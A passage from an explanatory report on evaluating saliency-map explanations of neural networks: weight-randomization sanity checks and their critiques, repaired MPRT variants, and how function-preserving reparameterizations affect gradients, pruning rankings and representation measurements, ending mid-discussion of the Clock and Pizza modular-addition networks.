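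The proof uses the fact that, on average, the random filters that match an image patch add up to a multiple of that patch. For example, a patch of two pixels might have the values (1, 0), and the four random filters might be (2, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, −1). A filter's unit turns on if the filter matches the patch, which here means that its first number is positive. The first two filters match, and they add up to (3, 0), a multiple of the patch. The plain gradient first multiplies each of them by the weight between its unit and the score, which is as likely to be negative as positive. With weights of 1 and −1, they add up to (1, 2), which no longer resembles the patch. Guided backpropagation removes the units with negative weights, so the remaining filters can't cancel in this way. When there are many filters, those that remain add up to a multiple of the patch, and the patches together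 make up the image.

The filters also have to be small, because the average settles with fewer filters when each covers a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colors are enough for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. The map's sharpness therefore comes largely from the network's design.

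Guided backpropagation recovers the image only partially when the network is trained. Filters in the first layer learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, and later layers remove more. In VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the method reproduced every fine detail of the image when the weights were random but left out much of the background when they were trained. The map therefore depends on the weights to some extent, which qualifies the 2018 finding of no change. It depends mostly on the early convolutional layers, which are randomized last when the randomization starts at the top layer and works down.

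The guided backpropagation map hardly depends on the class. When Nie and colleagues computed maps for a different class, the gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labeled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map again changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map still showed the panda almost as before. Because the guided backpropagation map looks nearly the same for "panda" and "busby", it can't explain why the network chose one over the other.

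### Rejecting a method for a task

Every explanation method is invariant to some changes in the model or the data, meaning that its output stays the same when they occur. Adebayo and colleagues advise against using a method for any task that depends on something the method is invariant to. For example, finding a fault in a trained network depends on the weights, so a method whose maps stay the same when the weights are random can't help.

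Under this rule, the judgment of a method depends on what it is used for. Guided backpropagation may be a reasonable way to bring out the outlines in a picture. Adebayo and colleagues also allow that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still show something about the network's architecture, since even untrained convolutional networks process images in useful ways, but they would limit such a map to tasks for which knowing the architecture is enough. Later critics questioned whether a changed or unchanged map is always good evidence, but the rule seems sound, and it also applies to changes other than randomization.

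### How researchers used the test in 2026

Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, but they disagree about how the older ones did. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing both tests and cite the 2018 paper. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, cite the same paper as showing that integrated gradients does poorly. Both readings have some basis, because the result depended on whether the measure kept the signs.

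The choice of similarity measure can change the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a network that produces an importance map along with its prediction. After full randomization of the weights, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means that the two are proportional. But the most important tenth of the image in one map overlapped with that in the other by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values get a high cosine similarity almost automatically, so anyone using only that measure would have concluded that the map does not depend on the weights.

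Lucatelli and colleagues applied the test to a weather-forecasting network, using its predictions for Hurricane Laura in 2020 and for 100 other cases. They randomized all the weights at once, five times with different random numbers, and compared the random networks' maps with one another as a control. For both integrated gradients and gradient times input, the trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than those maps resembled one another. This control is a better baseline than the 2018 comparison with noise because it measures how much similarity comes from the architecture alone.

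They also ran deletion tests, which leave the network unchanged. Replacing the inputs that a map ranked highest with average values changed the forecast more than replacing inputs in random order. This shows directly that the forecast depended on the highlighted inputs, which a weight test can't show.

Some saliency maps change less than the calculations behind them when a network's weights are randomized. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward calculation behind a map as a probability distribution over paths through the network, and measures the distance between the distributions for trained and randomized networks. For one method on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier, that distance was about as large as between two fully random networks, yet the maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454. The method does use the weights, but much of the difference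 disappears when the paths are added up into pixels. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map, which is fair because users see only the map.

Other papers use the test more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of VGG-16, mentions published shortcomings of top-down randomization, and calls the test a complementary diagnostic tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* takes from the 2018 work the general requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to show the explanation is wrong.

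Sarpong and Commey consider both tests necessary but not sufficient, so a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, had already found examples among methods that explain a prediction by showing a similar training image. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, passed the weight test. But they often selected an image from a different class, and a picture of a dog is an unconvincing explanation for a prediction of "cat". The selected image belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time, against 99.6% for the best method.

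Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomized ten layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and scored how much its saliency maps changed on a scale from 0 to 1. For gradient maps, the score was 0.848 when the network had been trained from scratch and 0.998 when it had been pretrained on ImageNet. For GradCAM, the score was 0.593 without pretraining and 0.904 with it. They also tested, for this network and another, whether maps from pretrained versions fell more often inside the regions people had marked as relevant. Half of the 60 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the rest favored pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch equally often.

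Both studies compare explanations with what people expect, so they mainly show that a method can pass the weight test and still give implausible explanations. Sarpong and Commey's curve shows that a method can also pass and give misleading explanations of the model. The gradient passed both tests in 2018, but at x = 1 it assigns 0.034 to an input that accounts for the entire output of 0.993.

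## When an explanation should survive randomization

The weight test penalizes a method if its maps stay similar after randomization. From 2018 onward, several groups of researchers argued that this is often a mistake. A faithful map may stay similar because part of the computation is unchanged, while a map that is mostly noise may change even though it is useless. The critics generally accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but they dispute how much a given randomization should change the explanation and how to measure that change.

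### Signs, black pixels and the input multiplier

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded their full study, reported that trained and random networks give similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, disagreed in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods*. They traced the similarity of integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits to the analysis, which dropped the signs of the values and counted the black pixels.

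As in the earlier five-pixel example, black pixels get zero in both maps, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. To measure how much these shared zeros raise the rank correlation once the signs are removed, Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of lists of 784 random positive numbers, one for each pixel of a digit image, and set the same entries to zero in both lists. With half the entries at zero, the correlation was already above 0.8.

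The correlation between maps from trained and randomized networks fell to 0 when the maps kept their signs. Without the signs, and with black pixels excluded, it fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the image. Two unrelated sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the same image, have an average correlation of 0.424, so we would expect about 0.4 even from two networks with nothing in common.

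Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the workshop paper did not show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. They concede that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, so the problem with maps of absolute values remains.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM scores were almost half those of the maps with it. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model, to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Its explanations changed after randomization whether or not they were multiplied by the input, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was close to zero. Each word enters BERT as a long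 list of numbers, and integrated gradients gives a value for each number. When the researchers add these values up to get one per word, positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's own pattern is left.

"Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification" concludes that findings about images do not carry over directly to text. But part of the contrast comes from using SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. By Spearman's correlation, the image maps also became unrelated to the originals after randomization, even when they were multiplied by the input. The paper recommends comparing explanations with and without this multiplication, which takes little extra work and would show how much of a map is simply the input.

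### Tasks where both networks should highlight the same thing

In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so if an untrained network responds to anything in the image, it responds to the digit, just as a trained network does. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that similar saliency maps for the two networks may then both be correct, in which case the similarity is not evidence against the saliency method. They suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centered object.

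They express the worry as a causal graph. The task determines which images the researcher uses and also what the trained network has learned, so it influences the map by two routes. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder and propose to average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the map for image x, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is an untrained network. The 2018 test is the special case in which all the tasks are natural, such as naming the digit.

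Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the image or attend to something unusual. In one, half the digits lacked their lower half, and the network had to identify the complete ones. In another, some images contained a rectangle or an empty circle besides the digit. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit. A third task put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation maps for trained and untrained networks differed visibly in all three tasks. In the espresso and baboon example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both photographs.

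The problem is the narrow range of tasks, and "confounding" is perhaps not the best word for it. The researcher swaps the networks and keeps the image fixed, so no hidden common cause can produce the difference between the maps. But a few tasks can't establish the general claim that "these maps do not depend on the weights", since a single counterexample refutes it. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without similarity scores, but the maps are enough for a counterexample.

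Yona and Greenfeld's result does not show that guided backpropagation can explain a choice between classes. A map may leave out what the network has learned to ignore and still look the same for "panda" and "busby", as Nie and colleagues found. Since guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass the test on the new tasks, Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that it may be too weak to help choose between methods.

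### Why noise gets the best score

The most thorough criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Part of it concerns the similarity measures. SSIM compares small patches at the same place in two maps, using a product that contains these two factors:

(2μ₁μ₂ + c) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

The μs are the average pixel values of the two patches, and the σ²s are their variances. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive when pixels that are bright in one patch tend to be bright in the other. The constants c and d depend on the range of pixel values.

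Researchers who run the weight test want this number to be low. If the averages and variances are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, its size is smallest when the covariance is zero, which makes the second factor d / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d). Independent noise has a covariance of zero, so a program that output new random pixels each time, without using the image or the network, would get a nearly perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman's correlation and for the squared difference between normalized maps.

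Adding noise even makes a method that ignores the weights look more sensitive to them. If a method returns the same map, with a variance of 1, for every network, the second factor is 1, the worst possible result. If we add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map, every map has a variance of 4 and the covariance between any two is still 1. Leaving out the constant d, the factor falls to 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25.

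Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, a phenomenon called gradient shattering, so the plain gradient's good result in 2018 may be partly due to how noisy its maps are.

Current practice has only partly adjusted. Cedro and Chlebus score a method by subtracting the absolute correlation between the maps from 1, so pure noise would score close to the maximum. Gradient maps scored higher than GradCAM maps in their study, but this is not a good reason to prefer gradients. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but keeps Spearman's correlation, which has the same weakness.

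### What randomization leaves in place

The weight test usually starts at the top of the network, so the lower layers are intact for most of its steps. At each of these steps, the network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact lower layers and g is the randomized upper ones. If an input does not affect φ, it cannot affect f, whatever g is. For example, if the bank's form also asked for shoe size and both units gave it a weight of 0, shoe size would have no effect on the score, whatever weights led from the units to the score. A faithful explanation would give shoe size a value of 0 both before and after the test randomized those weights.

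Binder and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG-16 by randomizing every layer above layer 12 five times, with different random numbers each time. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network and divides each unit's share among the inputs that contributed to it. Facial features, hats, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomization, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant. A map of the activations at layer 12, which does not involve the upper layers, had a similar pattern.

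The most active parts of the image also tend to stay prominent. Suppose a unit in a random layer has weights drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. It receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every value in one group is at least ten times every value in the other. If the larger values make a positive total contribution, the chance that the smaller values contribute more is at most about 3%. The unit's output is unpredictable, but the larger inputs still usually supply most of it. The proof covers only a single unit, but the VGG-16 maps are consistent with the result.

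Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. Randomizing the layer doesn't change this copy of the input. In the simplest case, the network's output is a sum in which only one term depends on the randomized weights, as in f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ on the skip connection and w₂ in the randomized layer. If randomization moves the weights from (3, 1) to (3, −1), the contributions of the two inputs at (1, 1) go from 3 and 1 to 3 and −1. A faithful method has to report 3 for the first input both times. A method that reported −2 and 4 after the randomization would appear more sensitive but would get both contributions wrong.

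Binder and colleagues randomized a late convolutional layer in ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections. The scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, and the LRP maps barely changed. When they split the maps by path, the part that passed through the skip connection stayed almost the same, while the weaker part through the randomized layer changed a lot.

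These arguments apply best to partial randomization. Once every layer is random, no learned features remain, and any similarity must come from the input and the architecture. *GeoXplain* (2026) reports results consistent with this for Aurora, a weather model. Its maps explaining Aurora's forecasts weakened as randomization moved from the output toward the input, and collapsed completely only once randomization included the encoder and the input tokenizer, which process the weather data first. Guided backpropagation is harder to defend on these grounds, because in 2018 its maps stayed similar even when the whole network was random.

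### The clash with occlusion tests

An occlusion test resembles the deletion tests on the weather network. It covers the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measures how quickly the network's output falls. Binder and colleagues ran such a test on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches in each image, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

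Binder and colleagues defend occlusion by pointing out that randomization produces a network that has little to do with any practical use. But they admit that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that the results depend on how one covers the patches.

A more specific reason to doubt the result for guided backpropagation is that its maps highlight edges, and blurring a patch removes edges. An ordinary edge detector might also do well on this test, but the comparison did not include one. *qZACH-ViT* draws the opposite lesson from a similar conflict. Two of the methods it compares did well when the researchers altered the image, but their maps had almost the same cosine similarity to the originals after full randomization, so the paper treats their good results with caution.

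Binder and colleagues accept the main claim of Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 paper, that changing the weights should change the network's behavior and therefore the explanation. They object to using the similarity score to rank methods, because in their view it can only help show whether randomization affects an explanation at all. Adebayo and colleagues had described their work as a stepping stone, not a verdict on existing methods.

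### Two repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the weight test, which the paper calls the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT).

Smooth MPRT reduces noise in the maps by averaging. It makes N slightly altered copies of the image, computes a map for each, and compares the average map for the trained network with the average for the randomized one. Much of the noise cancels out, so methods benefit less from having noisy maps. The recommended N is 50, because larger values hardly changed the results. On ImageNet, the similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, which made these methods look worse, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so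 noise seems to explain only a small part of it.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the map for the trained network, ê is the map for the random one, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram that sorts the pixel values into 100 bins. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly over many. If entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A map of random noise has about the same entropy for both networks, so it should score close to 0.

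In the experiments, random maps ranked lower than they had under the original test, though not always last. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best on every task.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves, from 0 to 1, in 16 settings. A reliable test should give steady results under tiny disturbances and different results under disruptive ones. One of the new versions had the highest score in every setting, but the improvement was modest. The averages over the 16 settings are 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original, and many of the individual differences are within the margin of error.

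The order of randomization made a larger difference. On ImageNet, the networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer, whether the researchers started at the top or the bottom, but the maps changed much more when the researchers started at the bottom. This was true even of guided backpropagation, whose maps had seemed almost unaffected when randomization started at the top. The yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend may be fair, but it does not rule out any of the methods tried here, because all of their maps changed to some degree.

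Efficient MPRT also depends on the doubtful assumption that the map for a random network should be more disordered than the map for the trained network. *Playing the Network Backward* mentions a fully randomized ResNet-50 whose output no longer depended on any region of the image, so two methods returned the same value everywhere. A constant map is correct for such a network, but its entropy is 0, so Efficient MPRT would give it −1, the lowest possible score.

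### Randomization as an intervention

Randomizing a layer is a clean intervention, in Woodward's sense, on the layer's weights taken together, because all of its effects come through those weights. But the test is supposed to show whether a map depends on what the network has learned, and randomization is not a clean intervention on that. It removes the learned features, but it can also change the size of the activations and how smoothly the output varies with the input, and either change can alter the map.

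Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that actually occurs. For integrated gradients on the Inception network, it averaged 2.8 with the trained weights and about 12.7 million after they randomized the top three groups of layers. They think the random weights made the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Larger outputs may also have contributed. In either case, the attribution maps probably changed in part for reasons other than the loss of learned features.

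Narrower interventions make it easier to say what has changed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes several, such as setting one unit to zero or copying an activation from one run of the network into another. These interventions can also mislead. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites findings that later parts of a network may compensate for a removed component, so that the component looks less important than it was. It also cites findings that changing activations can alter the network's behavior by a route the network does not normally use.

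A faithful explanation should change as much as the computation it describes, whatever the intervention. A researcher can check this by changing the inputs of the original and altered networks and comparing how their outputs respond. In the two-input model, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 3 whether the weights are (3, 1) or (3, −1), so the explanation of x₁'s effect should stay the same. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 1 with the first weights and raises it by 1 with the second, so the explanation of x₂'s effect should change.

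Binder and colleagues similarly propose measuring changes only for inputs the network responds to, and leaving out the part of the explanation that belongs to the skip connections. They warn that this is hard to define formally and that researchers might have to adapt it to each architecture. The weight test would then lose one of its main advantages, that people can run it the same way on almost any network.

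### What a map claims

A researcher has to know what an explanation claims before comparing it with the model's computation, and a heatmap doesn't specify what it claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that this is why tests of faithfulness disagree. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but it does not specify which claim must be accurate.

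One example of the disagreement uses a model that has four inputs and gives a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different values to the inputs and so rank different pairs highest. Infidelity here compares an explanation's values with the four drops. Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when only the top two inputs stay on, and comprehensiveness measures how much it drops when only those two are off.

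| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. Shanklin and colleagues think this is because the criteria test different claims, not because of measurement error. They think which claim matters depends on the purpose of the explanation.

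One of their examples concerns US lenders, which must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a method that would assign 2 of the 4 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either factor in the notice. The split may divide responsibility fairly, but it is poor advice for an applicant who wants to know what to correct.

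Shanklin and colleagues leave aside tests that alter the model, but their argument seems to apply to those tests too. In 2018, the integrated gradients map of a junco still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomized. If the map is meant to show which pixels the network responds to, it may be true of both the trained and the randomized network, in which case it should survive. If it is meant to show which pixels raised the score for "junco", it is probably false of the randomized network and should change. A map of absolute values can support only the first claim, since the second requires the signs. Anyone who runs the weight randomization test should therefore decide beforehand what the map is meant to show.

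## Networks with different weights and the same outputs

Unlike randomization, a function-preserving change alters a network's weights and leaves its behavior alone. The smallest useful example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₂ × max(0, w₁x)

With weights (2, 3), the output is 6x for every positive x and 0 otherwise. If we double w₁ and halve w₂, the weights become (4, 1.5) and every output stays the same. Doubling the input to max(0, ·), called a ReLU, doubles its output, so the same rescaling works in any network with ReLU units.

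| At x = 1 | Weights (2, 3) | Weights (4, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for the input x | 6 | 6 |
| Activation of the hidden unit | 2 | 4 |
| Fall in output when the hidden unit is set to 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for w₁ | 3 | 1.5 |
| Gradient for w₂ | 2 | 4 |

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. If gradients were used to rank the weights by importance, w₁ would rank higher before the rescaling and w₂ would rank higher after it, even though the network's outputs are the same.

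### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires attribution methods, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, to give identical results for any two such networks. They argue that how a network was built is irrelevant to how much credit each input gets. Training can also arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights depending on its random start, and they think this should not affect the credit.

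Gradients satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function. LRP does not, as two small networks from the paper show:

- f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks f and g differ only in that f subtracts 1 after applying the ReLU to x₁, while g subtracts it before. The order makes no difference if x₁ is at least 1, and both networks output 0 if x₁ is smaller. At the input (3, 1), both output 1. In its basic form, LRP splits this output in proportion to each input's contribution to the last step, leaving out constants. In f the inputs contribute 3 and −1, so LRP assigns them 1.5 and −0.5. In g they contribute 2 and −1, so LRP assigns them 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

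*Four Axiomatic Characterizations* (2023) states the rule more strongly, requiring an attribution to depend only on the mathematical function. It lists SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, among the methods that comply.

The axiom rules out methods whose results depend on how a network computes its function, but it does not require the results to depend on the network at all. An edge detector, which ignores the network, satisfies it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add an axiom they call sensitivity, a narrower use of the word than in this report so far. It requires that if an input and the baseline differ in only one value and produce different outputs, that value gets nonzero credit. Guided backpropagation violates this axiom. With x₁ at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output of f from 2 to 0, but guided backpropagation always gives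 x₂ zero credit.

### Moving the zero point

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a different change that does not affect predictions. They added a constant m to every input and changed each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, so a unit that computed w·x + b for the original input computes the same value for the shifted one. Everything after the first layer is then identical. They argue that the saliency map should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

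In their main experiment, a network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its twin used values from −1 to 0. Suppose one pixel with value x contributes 4x to the first network's score. Gradient times input assigns the pixel 4 if it is white and 0 if it is black. In the twin, the pixel contributes 4x + 4, so gradient times input assigns it 0 if it is white (x = 0) and −4 if it is black (x = −1). The choice of scale moves the credit from the digit to the background.

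The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as its baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros, which represents black in one network and white in the other. When the constant was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, integrated gradients failed with both baselines.

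Integrated gradients compares an image with a baseline, and its failures seem to come from leaving the choice of baseline unspecified. If an analyst shifts the baseline along with the images, the map stays the same whatever the shift. The test is therefore good at exposing a baseline of zero that nobody had a reason to choose. Passing it proves little, since guided backpropagation passes even though its maps barely depend on the later layers. Kindermans and colleagues also point out that someone can deliberately alter an explanation while the network's outputs stay the same.

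### Scores that change with the units

Researchers in 2026 found that several common measurements of a network's internal parts depend on arbitrary choices of scale or coordinates. One is the weight gradient. Engineers shrink language models by pruning, or removing the parts that matter least, and often judge a part's importance by the size of its gradients. The parts may be attention heads, which determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. A head compares words by multiplying two sets of numbers, one computed with query weights and the other with key weights.

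Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied each head's query weights by a number and divided its key weights by the same number. The products and outputs stay the same, but the gradients change as they do for w₁ and w₂. Kim ran 66 tests on models for GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and checked that no predicted label changed. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after the rescaling. Kim also proved that, if none of the gradients involved is zero, rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads.

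The scale of the weights used to rank a model's heads can determine whether the model still works after pruning. Kim tested this on ELECTRA, one of the models, which had been trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads, about 15% of the total, once using the original weights and once using rescaled ones. The two lists differed in only four heads, but the model pruned by the original ranking was right 50.92% of the time, close to guessing, while the other was right 94.84% of the time. So there is no special reason to treat the scale that training happened to produce as the right one.

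The imbalances that Kim found in published models are milder than the ones in these tests. But compression software often rescales weights before pruning, and even a mild rescaling led to a difference of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task. Switching off each head and measuring the effect gave the same top three heads in all 66 tests. Balancing the query and key weights before computing the gradients also made the rankings agree. The agreed rankings were not always good, since pruning by them could still reduce accuracy.

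Activations can also differ between networks that produce the same outputs. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the activations of five language models. A rotation mixes the coordinates but preserves all distances and angles. Matching changes to the surrounding weights cancel the rotation, so the outputs stay the same. Karasan then repeated a measurement that uses activations to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question.

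The measurement starts by counting how many main directions of variation to keep. It compares the activations with a copy in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately among the words, and keeps the directions that are stronger than in the copy. Suppose the activations are (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). All the variation lies along one coordinate, and shuffling can't weaken it, so the count is 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same points lie on a diagonal. Shuffling now moves points off the diagonal, and with enough points the count becomes 1.

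Three sets of questions and five rotations for each model gave 75 comparisons. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of passages and the verdict for 26%. Repeating the measurement with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts, so chance does not explain the changes. Some verdicts probably changed because Karasan set the cutoff on the unrotated model and reused it after rotation. When passages were compared two at a time, the order of their scores reversed for 10% of pairs in the median comparison. Two alternative scores that depend only on lengths and angles changed by less than one ten-millionth, and they distinguished the passages about as well.

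Some metrics rate the layers of a network from the weights alone. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, apply the rescaling of w₁ and w₂ to whole layers. They prove that this rescaling can make every metric on their main list, except alpha, arbitrarily large or small. Alpha describes how a layer's strength is spread over different directions, and rescaling the whole layer doesn't affect it.

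For alpha they used a rougher change. In 100 networks trained on handwritten digits, they reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. For three of the six layers, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average and left about 96% of predictions the same. Alpha often moved far outside the range from 2 to 6 that supposedly marks a well-trained layer. This is weaker evidence than Kim's, because the outputs did change a little and the reset layer had lost what it learned. A change might be correct for a metric that described only that layer. But people use alpha to judge the quality of whole models, and these models had hardly become worse.

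### Behavior and mechanism

An explanation of a network's behavior, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs, should stay the same under every function-preserving change, because what it describes has not changed. For example, "Raising x by one raises the output by 6" is true for positive x whether the weights are (2, 3) or (4, 1.5). This doesn't mean that every kind of explanation should stay the same whenever the outputs do.

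Other explanations describe the mechanism, the steps by which the network gets from input to output. These explanations should change when the algorithm changes, but not when only the units change. In a change of units, a fixed rule translates every intermediate value in one network into the matching value in the other, and interventions on matching values have the same effect. For the rescaling, the rule is "double the activation". Halving the hidden unit's activation halves the output in both versions.

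There is no such translation between networks that use different algorithms. Suppose a bank scores couples by their two incomes, which are never negative. One network adds the incomes in a single hidden unit and triples the result. Another passes each income through its own hidden unit, triples both and adds them. The two networks give every couple the same score, such as 15 for incomes of 2 and 3. But setting the first hidden unit to zero lowers that score to 0 in the first network and to 9 in the second. The explanation "The network pools the incomes before scoring them" is true only of the first network.

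This largely settles whether two models that make the same predictions must have the same explanation. They must if the explanation describes their behavior, but they need not if it describes their mechanism. LRP's different results for f and g then look less like a simple mistake, because the input x₁ does deliver 3 to the last step in f and 2 in g. The error comes when a user reads the map as a statement about how the output depends on x₁.

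Proportionality, the demand that an explanation cite only details that make a difference, gives a reason for drawing the line here. The size of the hidden activation doesn't affect any output, or what happens when someone switches the unit off. It matters only to someone who works with the raw numbers, such as the owner of a probe with a fixed threshold. Whether the network pools the incomes doesn't affect a couple's score, so a couple asking about their score don't need to know, but an engineer does because it affects what happens when a unit is removed.

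*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by Barbiero and colleagues. Under this proposal, if two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and lead to the same behavior, any difference between their explanations comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. The paper objects that this leaves unclear how a violation leads to a concrete failure. Kim's two pruned models are a fairly good answer to this objection, at least for one kind of measurement.

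### Two ways to add on a clock

Real networks rarely differ as neatly as the two for couples. The best-known case is in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12 and usually learned to place them on circles.

According to the paper, some networks then use a procedure called Clock, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total of 390 degrees is a full turn plus 30, which is the position of 1.

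Others use a procedure called Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies inside the circle, on a line through the center at 15 degrees. The halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 6 and 7, lies on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. Pizza's weakness is that the halfway point between opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the center, which lies on every such line and so doesn't identify the answer.

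The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c show the difference. Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle between neighboring numbers:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

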